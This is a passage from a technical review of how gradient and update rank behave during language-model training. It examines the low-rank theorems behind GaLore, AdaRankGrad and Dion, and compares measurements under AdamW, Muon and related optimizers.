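In the general bound, λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue, λ₂ is the next larger one, and G∥ is the part of the initial gradient G₀ that belongs to λ₁. After t steps,

stable rank of G ≤ stable rank of G∥ + ((1 − ηλ₂) / (1 − ηλ₁))²ᵗ · ‖G₀ − G∥‖F² / ‖G∥‖²,

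where ‖·‖F² is the sum of the squared strengths and ‖·‖² is the largest squared strength. For the example this gives 1 + 9/1.1²ᵗ, exactly the stable ranks in the table. The learning rate must be small enough that no component overshoots. A component with ηλ close to 2 flips its sign at every step and hardly shrinks.

The bound is only useful if G∥ has low rank. For a layer of input width n whose inputs span only N′ < n dimensions, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gradient's stable rank eventually falls to n/2 or less, but the bound is undefined in this case. They combine two limits. The gradient's rank is at most N′, because each example contributes a column times its input fᵢᵀ, and the rank of G∥ is at most n − N′, because G∥ here corresponds to λ = 0 and lies entirely in the unused input dimensions. But a gradient built from the inputs has no component in those dimensions, so G∥ is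 zero. Zhao and colleagues mention a zero G∥ as a rare failure case, but it always occurs under the conditions of this corollary. For example, with nine perpendicular inputs of equal length in ten dimensions and B equal to the identity, the whole gradient decays at one rate, so its stable rank can stay at 9 forever, above n/2 = 5.

AdaRankGrad's Lemma 1 states that the share of the gradient's total squared strength outside its strongest direction falls exponentially, so the gradient approaches rank one. The proof reuses Zhao and colleagues' argument but treats the largest squared strength of G∥ as the sum of them all. The two are equal only if G∥ already has rank one. If two of the ten directions in the example had λ = 0.1, the stable rank would approach 2 rather than 1.

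Even a unique slowest component can have full rank. One example is a 2 × 2 block with four training examples, in each of which B and C project onto perpendicular vectors. The four pairs of vectors are (1, 0) with (0, 1), (1, 1) with (1, −1), and the same two pairs swapped. All four products BGC are zero only when G is a multiple of the identity. With a little extra curvature in every direction, the identity becomes the slowest component and the gradient approaches a matrix of rank two. Zhao and colleagues claim rank one only when the slowest component is unique and equals one column times one row.

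### The premises in pretraining

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that transformers are not reversible, and they offer a separate argument that covers only the feed-forward matrix that projects up to the wider hidden layer. In this argument, each token's row of a transformed weight matrix grows along a fixed direction, and larger rows grow faster. A few rows become much larger than the rest, so the matrix and its gradient become low-rank. The argument requires linear activations, unchanging gradients from the later layers, and token embeddings that are all perpendicular to each other. Token embeddings cannot all be perpendicular when the vocabulary is larger than the embedding width, as in one 320-million-parameter model discussed below, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a width of 768.

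Language models also train with a softmax loss instead of squared error. The proof handles softmax by expanding the exponential around zero, which works only while the model's predictions are close to uniform over the vocabulary, as at the start of training. At that stage, the weights of the other layers, and therefore A, B and C, are also likely to change fastest. Zhao and colleagues say only that the constancy of A, B and C "can approximately hold for some time". Refael and colleagues adopt this assumption as if it followed from reversibility, but reversibility gives the form of the gradient and doesn't keep these matrices fixed.

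Even with frozen weights, A, B and C would change from step to step because every batch contains different text. We can add this to the example as independent noise of typical size s along each of the ten directions. The noise keeps moving the weights, so the true gradient no longer decays to zero. It settles at a typical size of s√(ηλ / (2 − ηλ)), which is 0.23s along each of the nine fast directions and 0.07s along the slow one. The slow direction, which would outlast the others without noise, now has the smallest true gradient. The fresh noise in each batch is larger than the true gradient along every direction, so the measured gradient has a stable rank of about 10.

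The predicted decay may also take longer than a training run. A 4,096 × 4,096 block has 16.8 million eigenvalues, and gradient descent is stable only if ηλ stays below 2 for all of them. If the eigenvalues were evenly spaced, the last term of the bound would need about four million steps to shrink by a factor of e, while GaLore's 7-billion-parameter run lasted 150,000 steps. Real eigenvalues need not be evenly spaced, but crowding near zero would make the relevant gap even smaller. The stable rank could still fall earlier as the steepest components decay, though we can't tell from the theorem how far.

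The formula for the decay doesn't hold for Adam or Muon, but the gradient can still lose rank with either. Without noise or momentum, Muon would shrink the gradient in the example by 0.1 per step in each fast direction and by 0.01 in the slow one. After ten steps, the gradient would be zero in the fast directions and 0.9 in the slow one. It would have rank one, although every update until then had rank ten.

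The failed premises remove the reason to expect a steady decline towards rank one, but they don't show that pretraining gradients have high rank. Refael and colleagues' supporting measurements come from fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, an older language model, on small classification tasks. In one feed-forward layer, the strongest direction held half of the gradient's squared energy at the first iteration, and the two strongest held 90%. Decay during that run can't explain a rank that was already so low at the start. In runs that began with a working rank of 4, their optimizer kept between 3.65 and 3.91 directions on average, well above one.

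Another line of theory derives low rank from the task rather than from convergence. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reviews results on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no activation functions in between. Suppose such a network learns a d × d target matrix of rank r, with suitably normalized inputs and scaled orthogonal starting weights. Throughout training, gradient descent then changes the directions of each weight matrix only within a 2r-dimensional subspace.

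The number 2r follows from the first gradient, which is a multiple of the weight matrix minus a matrix of rank r. The rank-r part leaves a direction of the weight matrix unaffected if it has no component along that direction's input pattern or output pattern. Each of these two requirements rules out at most r directions, so at least d − 2r directions stay fixed and change only in strength, all by the same factor. In a demonstration with d = 30 and r = 3, only six singular values and their patterns evolved.

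Next-token prediction has no target matrix whose rank would determine this number. Balzano and colleagues write that there is not yet a complete theory for nonlinear networks. Their nonlinear examples of low-rank weight changes are image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have only ten classes each.

### From the gradient to the applied update

A low-rank gradient would not guarantee a low-rank update. *Efficient LoRA Synchronization for Distributed On-Policy Post-Training* (Li, Ju and Voigt, 2026), another version of *Train High, Ship Low*, derives how the optimizer changes the rank. It states its results for the thin matrices of LoRA adapters, but the algebra holds for any matrix.

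Momentum is a weighted sum of past gradients, so its rank can be as high as the sum of their ranks, but older gradients have less weight. With the usual averaging factor of 0.9, a stream of unrelated rank-one gradients gives a momentum buffer with roughly ten substantial directions.

Adam then multiplies each entry of the momentum by its own factor Λᵢⱼ = 1 / (√vᵢⱼ + ε). If the momentum has rank one, its entries are uᵢwⱼ for some column u and row w, and the update's entries are uᵢΛᵢⱼwⱼ. The update is then Λ with its rows scaled by u and its columns scaled by w, so it has the same rank as Λ as long as u and w contain no zeros. Li and colleagues prove that Λ has full rank for all but a vanishingly small set of possible v, and that three rank-one gradients are enough to produce a v that gives Λ full rank.

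Dividing the momentum elementwise by √v can raise its rank, even in a 2 × 2 block. Suppose the momentum has rows (2, 4) and (3, 6), so its rank is one. If √v has the same entries, every entry of the update is 1 and the rank stays at one. If the last entry of √v is 12 instead of 6, the update has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0.5) and its rank is two.

However, the stable rank of that update is only 1.02. Li and colleagues make the same distinction. They have no formula for how evenly Adam spreads strength across directions, so they rely on their simulation with random rank-one gradients. By the third update, the strongest direction held 49% of the momentum's squared energy and 37% of the applied update's. By then, momentum had done more than Adam's division to spread the energy. Unlike the simulation's random gradients, successive pretraining gradients share directions, so momentum should spread their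 energy less.

Muon can't raise the rank of its input, but it makes the singular values of its updates nearly equal, which is the worst case for truncation. Li and colleagues trained a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles and compressed either its gradients or its applied updates to rank one. Under Muon, the model solved 63.1% of the puzzles within four attempts with compressed gradients, but only 6.5% with compressed updates. Lion uses only the sign of each entry, so it tends to turn low-rank inputs into higher-rank updates, yet the model solved 63.7% with compressed gradients and 63.2% with compressed updates, so rank alone evidently doesn't determine how much damage truncation does.

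GaLore avoids the problem by running Adam inside the projected space, so its update can never exceed the working rank r. But even if the projected gradient came close to rank one, Adam would still generally produce an update of rank r.

### What GaLore needs to converge

Zhao and colleagues prove that GaLore with a fixed projection and plain gradient descent converges if A, B and C vary slowly enough with the weights. Convergence here means that the projected gradient goes to zero. The full gradient can remain large outside the subspace, so, as they note, good progress within the subspace doesn't imply good progress overall.

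Convergence of the full gradient is harder to prove. As He and colleagues explain, standard proofs for compressed gradients require a compressor that either is correct on average or always removes at least a fixed share of the error. A fresh SVD has the second property, since the r strongest of n directions always hold at least r/n of the gradient's squared norm. But GaLore reuses its projection P for 200 steps, and a later gradient can be perpendicular to all of P's columns, in which case its projection is zero.

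He et al. proved that GaLore still converges in three settings. Without gradient noise, the error falls as 1/T over T steps. With noise, it falls as 1/√T if the noise is equally strong in all directions, or if the batch size grows with √T, so that a run four times as long needs batches twice as large. They point out that none of these settings fits ordinary language-model training, which uses a fixed batch size and has uneven noise. The noise is most harmful near a minimum, where the low-rank theorems also predict the lowest rank.

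GoLore, which uses random projections, provably converges at a rate of 1/√T under ordinary gradient noise and with a fixed batch size, but it did no better than GaLore when *Breaking the Frozen Subspace* tested both. An asymptotic guarantee is thus a poor guide to which method does best in a run of realistic length. Refael and colleagues also prove that AdaRankGrad converges, but only for reversible layers trained by plain gradient descent with noise-free gradients.

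### Column normalization in Dion

In Dion's applied update PQᵀ, the r columns of Q have length one but need not be perpendicular. Nakamori, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Orth-Dion*, study the consequences. The columns of P are perpendicular and of length one, so the singular values of the update are those of Q. Their squares sum to r, the total squared length of the columns, so the largest singular value ν satisfies

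1 ≤ ν ≤ √r.

The largest strength equals 1 if the columns are perpendicular and √r if they are all parallel. For example, two columns at an angle of 60° give strengths of 1.22 and 0.71 instead of 1 and 1. Lowering the learning rate would bring the larger strength back to 1 but weaken the other further.

Orth-Dion replaces the column scaling with a QR orthogonalization, which subtracts from each column its component along earlier columns and then scales the remainder to length one. This makes all r nonzero singular values of the update equal 1. The extra computation grows as nr², which is small compared with the power iteration's mnr when r is much smaller than m. The devices exchange the same amount of data as before.

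The convergence bound contains ν because the loss is curved. A step with learning rate η gains an amount proportional to η but can lose up to ½Lν²η², where L measures the curvature along low-rank directions. With the best learning rate, the smallest gradient seen in T steps is at most about

√(2(f₀ − f*)Lν² / T),

where f₀ is the initial loss, f* is the lowest possible loss, and the size of a gradient is the sum of its r largest strengths. The number of steps needed for a given gradient size thus grows with ν². In the worst case at r = 256, Dion would need 256 times as many steps as Orth-Dion.

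Nakamori and colleagues measured ν while pretraining a 320-million-parameter model with the Llama 3 architecture on 3.2 billion tokens:

| Working rank | Average ν in Dion | Highest point of the curve over training | Worst case √r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.20 | about 2.1 | 9.8 |
| 192 | 1.28 | about 2.5 | 13.9 |
| 384 | 1.34 | about 2.9 | 19.6 |

The measured inflation rises with rank but is far below the worst case. At rank 384, about 33% of individual updates reportedly had ν above 2 and about 10% had ν above 3. Since ν is never below 1, those shares imply an average of at least 1.43. The reported average is lower, so it can't describe the same set of updates as the distribution. Orth-Dion's ν stayed at 1 throughout, as it must.

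If the average ν determined the speed of training, Dion would need 1.4 to 1.8 times as many steps as Orth-Dion. In practice, Orth-Dion reached Dion's best loss in 12–13% fewer steps at all three ranks. This gain is useful but much smaller than the bound suggests, and it doesn't grow with rank.

Nakamori and colleagues attribute the gain entirely to scaling, because both versions of Q span the same subspace and so give the same P at the next step. But their appendix reports that the part of the buffer outside the chosen subspace is about 35% of the buffer's size for Dion and 0.7% for Orth-Dion, which is hard to reconcile with identical tracking.

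QR also doesn't always give the update that Muon would make within the subspace. Muon pairs each output pattern with its own input pattern, whereas QR only makes the columns perpendicular. For a buffer with strengths 2 and 1, suppose P spans both output patterns but is rotated by 45° relative to them. The ideal update captures the full sum of strengths, 3, while the QR update captures 2.85. The proof bounds this shortfall by the error in the subspace, which is zero here, so the bound fails in this example. The shortfall is small and shrinks as repeated power iterations turn the columns of P towards the individual singular vectors. Once P's columns match those vectors, Dion's columns are perpendicular without QR, so adding QR no longer changes the update.

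### The spectral tail

Orth-Dion's guarantee also depends on the directions that it leaves out. With σₖ for the k-th largest singular value, M for the buffer and G for the gradient, the proof requires

(σᵣ₊₁(M) / σᵣ(M)) · (1 + σ₁(G) / σᵣ(G)) < 1.

The second factor is at least 2, so the buffer's spectrum must drop by more than half at the working rank r. If the gradient's strongest direction is ten times as strong as its r-th, the drop must be more than elevenfold. Individual steps may violate this condition if the product over longer stretches still shrinks. In a spectrum that falls smoothly by a factor of ten over 384 directions, neighboring strengths differ by only 0.6%, so no working rank in that range comes close to meeting the condition.

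The directions below a sharp drop may still matter, so Nakamori and colleagues also assume that the tail is small, meaning that the gradient's largest omitted singular value, σᵣ₊₁(G), never exceeds some τ about the size of the learning rate. In the theorem the learning rate is proportional to 1/√T, so a run four times as long needs a tail half as large. If the tail is larger, the bound on the gradient gains a term of order τ that doesn't shrink with more steps. The proof can't guarantee a gradient below this error floor, but training may well reach one.

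The floor may also be too optimistic, because error feedback lets a small tail accumulate. Suppose the gradient has strength 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another at every step, and the working rank is 1. The tail is 0.1, but the stored error grows by 0.1 per step. After about 100 steps it reaches 10, which is 100 times the tail, and overtakes the main direction. The proof does not account for this growth, even though its own bound allows it. The bound on the new stored error is the sum of τ, the old stored error and a tracking term, so applying it repeatedly adds another τ each time.

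Persistent tails of this kind may be uncommon. In a 45-million-parameter GPT-2 model, Nakamori and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about −0.01 between the parts of the gradient that successive steps left out. If the small component in the example changed sign at random, its stored error would typically take around 10,000 steps to reach the same size. However, batch noise can hide a weak persistent signal in such a measurement, and the theorem covers only gradients without noise. Noise spread over many directions would increase the tail, so the τ that matters in pretraining depends on both the batch size and the model.

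## How effective rank changes during pretraining

In the most detailed measurements of pretraining, the effective rank of the gradient rises early, stays at roughly a third of its maximum, and rises again at the end as the learning rate falls. Researchers have reported a steady decline in gradient rank during reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but not in the pretraining runs they have measured. The rank of the weights follows a different pattern that depends on the optimizer and the initialization.

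### Gradients in a small language model

Goyal and Ramkumar recorded these curves while training their small 12-layer transformer on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text. They computed effective rank from the unsquared singular values and averaged it over all the weight matrices. They compared AdamW, Muon and several "targeted" versions of Muon, which orthogonalize only the singular values above or below a threshold. Each curve comes from a single random seed, so small differences between curves mean little.

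The gradient's effective rank mostly stayed below about 280, which is 36% of the maximum. A 768 × 768 matrix of independent random numbers has an effective rank of about 620, so the gradients' singular values are much more uneven than those of such noise. Within each gradient matrix, the singular values spread over many orders of magnitude.

The same experiments show roughly how the energy is distributed. When Goyal and Ramkumar orthogonalized all but the few largest singular values of each matrix, the orthogonalized part held only about 13% of the momentum buffer's energy, leaving about 87% in those few. In another run, with a much lower threshold, the strongest 28% of directions held 96% of the energy. Both figures are averages over matrices, and they don't show whether the concentration changes during training.

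A matrix can have this much concentration and still have an effective rank in the hundreds. For example, a matrix with five singular values of 32 and 763 of 1 has 87% of its energy in five directions, but its effective rank is about 506. A low-rank optimizer with a working rank of a quarter of the width would probably keep most of the energy in matrices like these while dropping several hundred weak directions.

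The optimizers differ most at the start. The gradient's effective rank rises quickly under Muon, while under AdamW it is the lowest of any optimizer for the first hundred steps and takes a few hundred steps to catch up. The gradient at given weights doesn't depend on the optimizer, so the difference must come from the weights each optimizer has reached. In this model, the matrices that produce each layer's output start at zero. Muon can give such a matrix a full-rank update in one step, while AdamW moves each entry by a bounded amount and needs many steps to build up rank.

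This slow start probably affects other blocks too. The error signal for the attention value matrix passes back through the attention-output matrix, so if the output matrix has only a few strong directions, the signal reaching the value matrix will also have few. AdamW's low initial gradient rank may therefore result partly from zero initialization, and it might not appear in models initialized differently.

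### The learning-rate cooldown

Goyal and Ramkumar lowered the learning rate linearly over the last 600 of the 1,530 steps. During this cooldown, the gradient's effective rank rose for every optimizer, as the leading singular values shrank while the bulk of the spectrum stayed the same.

They explain this by picturing the loss as a river valley, following Wen and colleagues (2024). The weights bounce between steep valley walls while drifting slowly along a nearly flat floor. With an optimizer that takes steps of fixed length, such as Muon, the size of the bounces and the gradient along the walls are both proportional to the learning rate, while the gradient along the floor hardly changes. The table shows this for a gradient with five steep directions and 95 flat ones.

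| Learning rate | Each steep direction | Each flat direction | Effective rank | Stable rank | 90% energy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 100 | 1 | 12 | 5.0 | 5 |
| One tenth | 10 | 1 | 66 | 6.0 | 41 |
| One hundredth | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The rank rises here only because a few strong directions fade, while none of the weak ones becomes stronger. The theorem that predicts a decline in gradient rank relies on much the same process, in which steep components also shrink before flat ones. Whether the rank then falls or rises depends on how many flat directions remain. If there is only one, the gradient approaches rank one, and if there are hundreds, its rank rises.

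The valley picture is one possible explanation for why the bulk stays the same while the leading directions shrink. Another is that the bulk is made up of batch noise, whose size doesn't depend directly on the learning rate.

The momentum buffer gives a partial check on whether the gradient flips sign at every step along the wall directions while holding steady along the floor directions. With ordinary momentum and μ = 0.95, the buffer multiplies a constant component of the gradient by 20, independent noise by about 3, and a component that flips sign at every step by about a half. If the wall directions did flip this way, the momentum's spectrum would be far flatter than the gradient's. Goyal and Ramkumar found instead that momentum thinned out the weakest end of the spectrum and otherwise shifted it without much change in shape. The gradient may take more than one step to change sign along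 the wall directions, or both parts of the spectrum may contain a lot of noise. One gradient per step isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

Under either explanation, a low-rank optimizer with a fixed working rank keeps a smaller share of the gradient late in the cooldown. In the example, the five strongest directions hold 99.8% of the energy at first and 84% after the learning rate has fallen tenfold. Finding out whether the dropped part is useful requires removing it and measuring the effect on the loss.

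### Layer type and depth

In *Muown*, Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) measured the effective rank of gradients for different types of weight matrix while training a 124-million-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Their optimizer, Muown, splits each weight matrix into row lengths and row directions, then applies Adam to the lengths and Muon to the directions. At each measured step, they sampled eight minibatch gradients, computed the effective rank of each as a fraction of the maximum, and averaged the results. The average was higher under Muown than under Muon throughout training for every type of matrix they plotted.

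The curves for Muon and Muown describe different matrices. Lion and colleagues measured the gradient with respect to the weights for Muon, but with respect to a matrix that sets only the row directions for Muown. Removing each row's component along the corresponding row of weights from the first gradient, then rescaling the rows, gives the second. This can change the spectrum even if the weights are identical, so some of the gap between the curves may come from the change of variables. Measuring both gradients in both models would show how much.

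Goyal and Ramkumar's threshold experiments show that the overall strength of the momentum varies a lot between matrices, though they don't break down gradient rank by depth. When they orthogonalized only singular values above one of the larger thresholds, most of the deeper layers had no singular values above it and practically stopped training. Effective rank doesn't measure these differences in scale. Because of them, a low-rank optimizer that selected directions by an absolute cutoff would treat layers very unequally, even if their spectra had the same shape.

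### Applied updates

The effective rank of the applied update depends mainly on the optimizer. In Goyal and Ramkumar's runs, it was higher for Muon than for AdamW, and lowest for the variants that orthogonalize only the top of the spectrum. The variants that orthogonalize the bottom produced updates much like Muon's.

Liu and colleagues tracked updates in a larger model, also trained on FineWeb, with 613 million parameters, 16 layers and a width of 1,024. They used the same entropy measure and plotted the query-key, value-output and feed-forward matrices separately. Muon's updates had nearly full effective rank in all three groups, as expected. The learning rate was 0.5, at which Muon is unstable, but this probably matters little for Muon's curves, because orthogonalization makes the singular values of almost any momentum matrix nearly equal.

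Two other optimizers, SPECTRA and Soft Musec, reduce the singular values above a threshold and leave the weaker ones nearly unchanged. Their updates had a much lower effective rank than Muon's. This clipping can only make the spectrum more even, so the effective rank of the momentum must have been lower still. The momentum in this model was therefore also well short of full rank, at least at this unusually high learning rate.

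As training went on, the effective rank of Soft Musec's updates fell below that of SPECTRA's in all three groups. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the optimizers' different momentum buffers. Soft Musec stores the clipped matrix, so a once-strong direction fades soon after new gradients stop reinforcing it. SPECTRA stores the unclipped matrix, in which old strong directions can stay above the threshold for longer.

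Dong and Sawin (2026), in *Muon^p*, raise each singular value to a power such as one third instead of setting it to one. They report that effective rank declines slowly during training from scratch under Muon and much more sharply under Muon^p, especially early on. It is unclear whether their curves describe weights or updates. They define the measure for a matrix W, but their appendix cites the curves as evidence that Muon's updates are not truly full-rank. If the curves describe updates, the decline under Muon^p suggests that the momentum's singular values became more uneven during training, which would be hard to reconcile with Goyal and Ramkumar's gradient results. If they describe weights, the decline is less surprising, because randomly initialized weights start with a high effective rank.

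### Weights under AdamW and Muon

Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that AdamW greatly reduces the effective rank of the weights during training but Muon does not. Goyal and Ramkumar found the same in their model. They measured the value, attention-output and feed-forward matrices separately and averaged the results for each type across layers.

The optimizers differ in how their updates change the singular values of a weight matrix. For a singular value σᵢ with output direction uᵢ and input direction vᵢ, a small update Z changes σᵢ by about uᵢᵀZvᵢ. If this quantity is positive and largest for the strongest directions, those directions grow faster than the rest and the effective rank falls. The other components of Z mostly rotate the directions and barely change the singular values.

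Most of each optimizer's update was rotational. The small remainder was largest along the weights' leading directions under AdamW, but spread almost evenly across directions under Muon. AdamW therefore tends to strengthen directions that are already strong. The rotational share rose over training for every optimizer, and it rose fastest during the cooldown.

How effective rank changes also depends on the starting weights. A square random matrix of this width starts with an effective rank of around 620, so training can lower it substantially. The attention-output matrices start at zero and have to gain rank. Under AdamW, their effective rank kept rising through the end of the run. A 250-step warmup, in which the learning rate starts low and increases, raised the final effective rank of the weights under AdamW but did not change it under Muon.

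*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) reports a similar contrast between Muon and AdamW in a 124-million-parameter NanoGPT model trained for 5,000 steps on OpenWebText. The entropy of the singular values was higher under Muon in every type of attention matrix at every checkpoint. The average gap was 0.38, which corresponds to an effective rank about 46% higher. In the attention input projection, the effective rank was 58.0 under Muon and 22.2 under AdamW, which corresponds to an entropy gap of 0.96, far above the average.

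This is weaker evidence than Goyal and Ramkumar's. It comes from a single seed, and the optimizers shared hyperparameters, so some may not have been well tuned. Another weakness is that an AI system did the research and wrote all but one section of the paper, though the human authors inspected the logs and numerical summaries.

Beneventano and colleagues also compared text with images, measuring stable rank in three runs per optimizer. In training on Shakespeare's works, the stable rank of the weights fell under AdamW but not under Muon. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, it did not collapse under either optimizer. If these results hold up, AdamW's effect on the weights depends on the task or the architecture as well as on the update rule.

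A low weight rank doesn't imply a low gradient rank. During the cooldown in Goyal and Ramkumar's AdamW run, weight rank fell in most blocks while gradient rank rose. An optimizer that sets its working rank from the weights' spectrum could therefore lower that rank just as the gradient spreads over more directions.

### Steady decline in reinforcement learning

The clearest reports of falling gradient rank come from Chen, Zhao and Wen (2026), in *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They started from pretrained Qwen3 models and trained them on mathematics problems. For each problem, the model generated 16 answers and a program checked which were correct. The training algorithm, GRPO, then made answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely and the others less likely.

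In the 1.7-billion-parameter model under AdamW, the energy rank of the gradient fell steadily after a brief initial transient, while the share of energy in the 32 strongest directions rose. Chen, Zhao and Wen also plotted an entropy-based effective rank for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It fell in both and was higher in the larger model throughout.

This last measure differs from the effective rank in the pretraining studies. It comes from the paper's adaptive optimizer, Ares, which computes the entropy from squared singular values and uses only about 74 leading directions (the maximum working rank of 64 plus ten extra for accuracy). The result can't exceed 74, and changes in the rest of the spectrum don't affect it, so it could fall even while a gradient spread into hundreds of weak directions. The energy-rank and top-32 curves are better evidence that the gradient was becoming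 more concentrated.

The table sets these results and Refael and colleagues' measurements from fine-tuning RoBERTa against the pretraining result.

| | Goyal and Ramkumar | Chen and colleagues | Refael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | pretraining from scratch | reinforcement learning on pretrained models | fine-tuning of a pretrained model |
| Learning signal | next token | correctness of whole answers | class labels |
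| Main measure | entropy of all singular values | energy rank, top-32 energy share | energy share of the strongest directions |
| Optimizer | AdamW, Muon and variants | AdamW | AdaRankGrad |
| Gradient rank | rises early and in the cooldown | falls steadily | very low from the first step |

The choice of optimizer can't explain the disagreement, since AdamW appears on both sides. The measures also differ, and early in pretraining an energy rank might well have behaved differently from the entropy measure. But during the cooldown, the leading singular values shrank while the bulk stayed the same. This lowers the leading directions' share of the energy, so an energy rank would most likely have risen too.

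The decline in the gradient's rank during reinforcement learning seems to depend largely on rewards that carry information. Chen and colleagues ran a control with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the tokens of given answers, as in pretraining, and the gradient's energy spread out slightly instead of concentrating. In another control, they kept the reinforcement learning setup but assigned rewards at random, which removed most of the concentration. Neither starting from a pretrained model nor training on the model's own answers is therefore enough to make the gradient lose rank.

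One possible cause is how GRPO uses rewards. If all 16 answers to a problem are correct, or all are wrong, each answer's reward equals the group's average and the problem contributes nothing to the gradient from the reward. As the model improves, more problems may drop out, leaving the gradient to combine fewer independent examples. If so, the decline would partly reflect a shrinking supply of useful examples rather than a change in the shape of the loss. With random rewards, the number of contributing problems would stay about the same. Counting those problems during training would be a simple test of this explanation.

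Fine-tuning on class labels also supplies relatively little information per example. With two classes, the error on each text is a single number, whereas in pretraining the error at every token position has an entry for each token in the vocabulary. The low rank in RoBERTa's gradients may come more from this difference than from any change during training. Among these post-training results, the supervised control is the closest match to pretraining with a low-rank optimizer, and it gives no reason to plan for a steadily falling rank.

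### Batch noise and scale

Increasing the batch size could considerably raise or lower the measured rank. When a batch has very few examples, adding more raises the rank, as Gurung and Campbell saw in their small image network. In language-model pretraining, where a batch holds hundreds of thousands of tokens, a larger batch mainly averages out noise, which should lower the effective rank if the true gradient is concentrated in a few directions.

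Two studies with different batch sizes could report very different effective ranks for models in the same state of training, because larger batches reduce gradient noise. Suppose the true gradient has five directions of strength 10, and batch noise adds a strength of 1 in each of 95 others. The effective rank is 66. With the same weights and true gradient, a batch four times as large halves the noise and reduces the effective rank to 42, and one 16 times as large reduces it to 24. Real gradient noise is less uniform than in this example, since it passes through the same layers as the signal, so the effect may be smaller.

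Lion and colleagues computed the effective rank of each of eight gradients per step and averaged the results, which gives the typical rank of one minibatch gradient. Averaging the gradients before computing the rank would have directly tested the effect of an eightfold larger batch. Liu and colleagues doubled the batch size about 400 steps into training, but they also raised the learning rate by 52% and widened the attention window at the same point, so a jump in their curves there would not show the effect of batch size alone.

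All the pretraining measurements with a stated model size come from small models. Lion and colleagues trained models with up to 2.7 billion parameters but report gradient rank only at 124 million. Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 1.63 billion and report update rank at 613 million. The only gradient curves that compare AdamW with Muon come from Goyal and Ramkumar's run, which used less than a billion tokens, while large language models now train on trillions.

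At large scale, these studies did not measure the effective rank of gradients or of AdamW's updates over a full run, how either varies with depth, or the share of gradient energy in the leading directions over time. They did not measure the effect of batch size even in the small models. A run of trillions of tokens also has far more steps before the cooldown than the 930 here, so these experiments could have missed a slow decline over that period.

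## Experiments that alter or discard parts of the spectrum

Most directions in a pretraining gradient are weak. Measuring rank can't show whether these directions help the model learn, because useful signal and batch noise can have the same spectrum. Researchers have therefore changed how far the optimizer moves the weights along strong and weak directions and compared the final losses. In small language models, the weak directions help a great deal if the optimizer takes large enough steps along them.

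### Splitting the momentum at a threshold

Goyal and Ramkumar built Spectrally Targeted Muon to orthogonalize only part of the momentum M. It separates strong from weak directions with matrix multiplications alone, which avoids a slow SVD:

1. Form A = MᵀM − τ²I, where τ is the threshold and I is the identity matrix. Each input pattern vₖ of M is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue σₖ² − τ², which is positive if σₖ lies above the threshold and negative if it lies below.
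2. Run Newton–Schulz on A to push the positive eigenvalues to 1 and the negative ones to −1. Call the result S.
3. Compute P_top = (I + S)/2, which keeps only the directions above the threshold, and P_bottom = (I − S)/2, which keeps only those below.
4. Orthogonalize M to get O, and combine the pieces.

The top-targeted update, OP_top + MP_bottom, sets the strong directions to strength one and leaves the weak ones at their raw strength. The bottom-targeted update, MP_top + OP_bottom, does the opposite.

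In the language model, every singular value of the momentum was far below one, and τ ranged from 0.0001 to 0.003. Directions that kept their original singular values therefore hardly moved the weights. In a top-targeted run, a weak direction received at most 0.3% of the step that a strong one did, so these runs resemble a low-rank optimizer that drops the spectral tail and has no error feedback. The bottom-targeted runs nearly remove the strongest directions.

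| Threshold τ | Top-targeted loss | Bottom-targeted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 3.875 | 3.309 |
| 0.001 | 3.714 | 3.409 |
| 0.0004 | 3.573 | 3.633 (spikes) |
| 0.0002 | 3.486 | 3.739 (spikes) |
| 0.0001 | 3.425 | 3.772 (spikes) |

Averaged over three seeds, the final validation loss was 3.280 for Muon, 3.396 for AdamW with a learning-rate warmup, and 3.468 for AdamW without one.

The best bottom-targeted run orthogonalized all but the few largest singular directions of each matrix, and its final loss was within 0.03 of Muon's. Adding an unnecessary warmup to Muon raised the loss by about as much, to 3.309, and cutting Muon's learning rate to a tenth raised it slightly more, to 3.332. The orthogonalized directions accounted for at most 13% of the momentum's squared magnitude in the best bottom-targeted run and between 32% and 96% in the top-targeted runs, yet every top-targeted run had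 a higher final loss than AdamW with warmup.

Small steps don't explain why the top-targeted runs fell behind. Goyal and Ramkumar repeated three runs with higher learning rates, which appear to bring the overall size of the update up to Muon's. For example, an update with 28% of the directions has about 53% of Muon's size, and dividing the standard rate of 0.05 by 0.53 gives the 0.095 they used at τ = 0.0001. The loss rose from 3.425 to 3.521 in that run and from 3.875 to 4.800 at τ = 0.003. Each check used one seed.

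### Why captured energy is a poor guide

At τ = 0.0001, the top-targeted update lifted about 28% of the directions, which held 96% of the energy. A rule that picks the working rank to capture 95% of the momentum's energy would keep roughly the same set. The run's loss was still 0.145 higher than Muon's, which corresponds to about 16% higher perplexity. The bottom-targeted update did much better with the small share of the energy that such a rule would discard.

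Energy measures how well a few directions approximate the momentum matrix, but Muon's update isn't meant to approximate that matrix. For a small step, each direction lowers the loss by about its strength in the gradient times its strength in the update. Under plain SGD this product is proportional to σ², so energy is the right measure of a direction's immediate contribution. Under an orthogonalized update it is proportional to σ. In the earlier example of a matrix with five singular values of 32 and 763 of 1, the five strong directions hold 87% of the energy but supply only 17% of the immediate loss reduction under Muon. (This treats the momentum as if it were the true gradient. Any part that is pure noise contributes nothing on average.)

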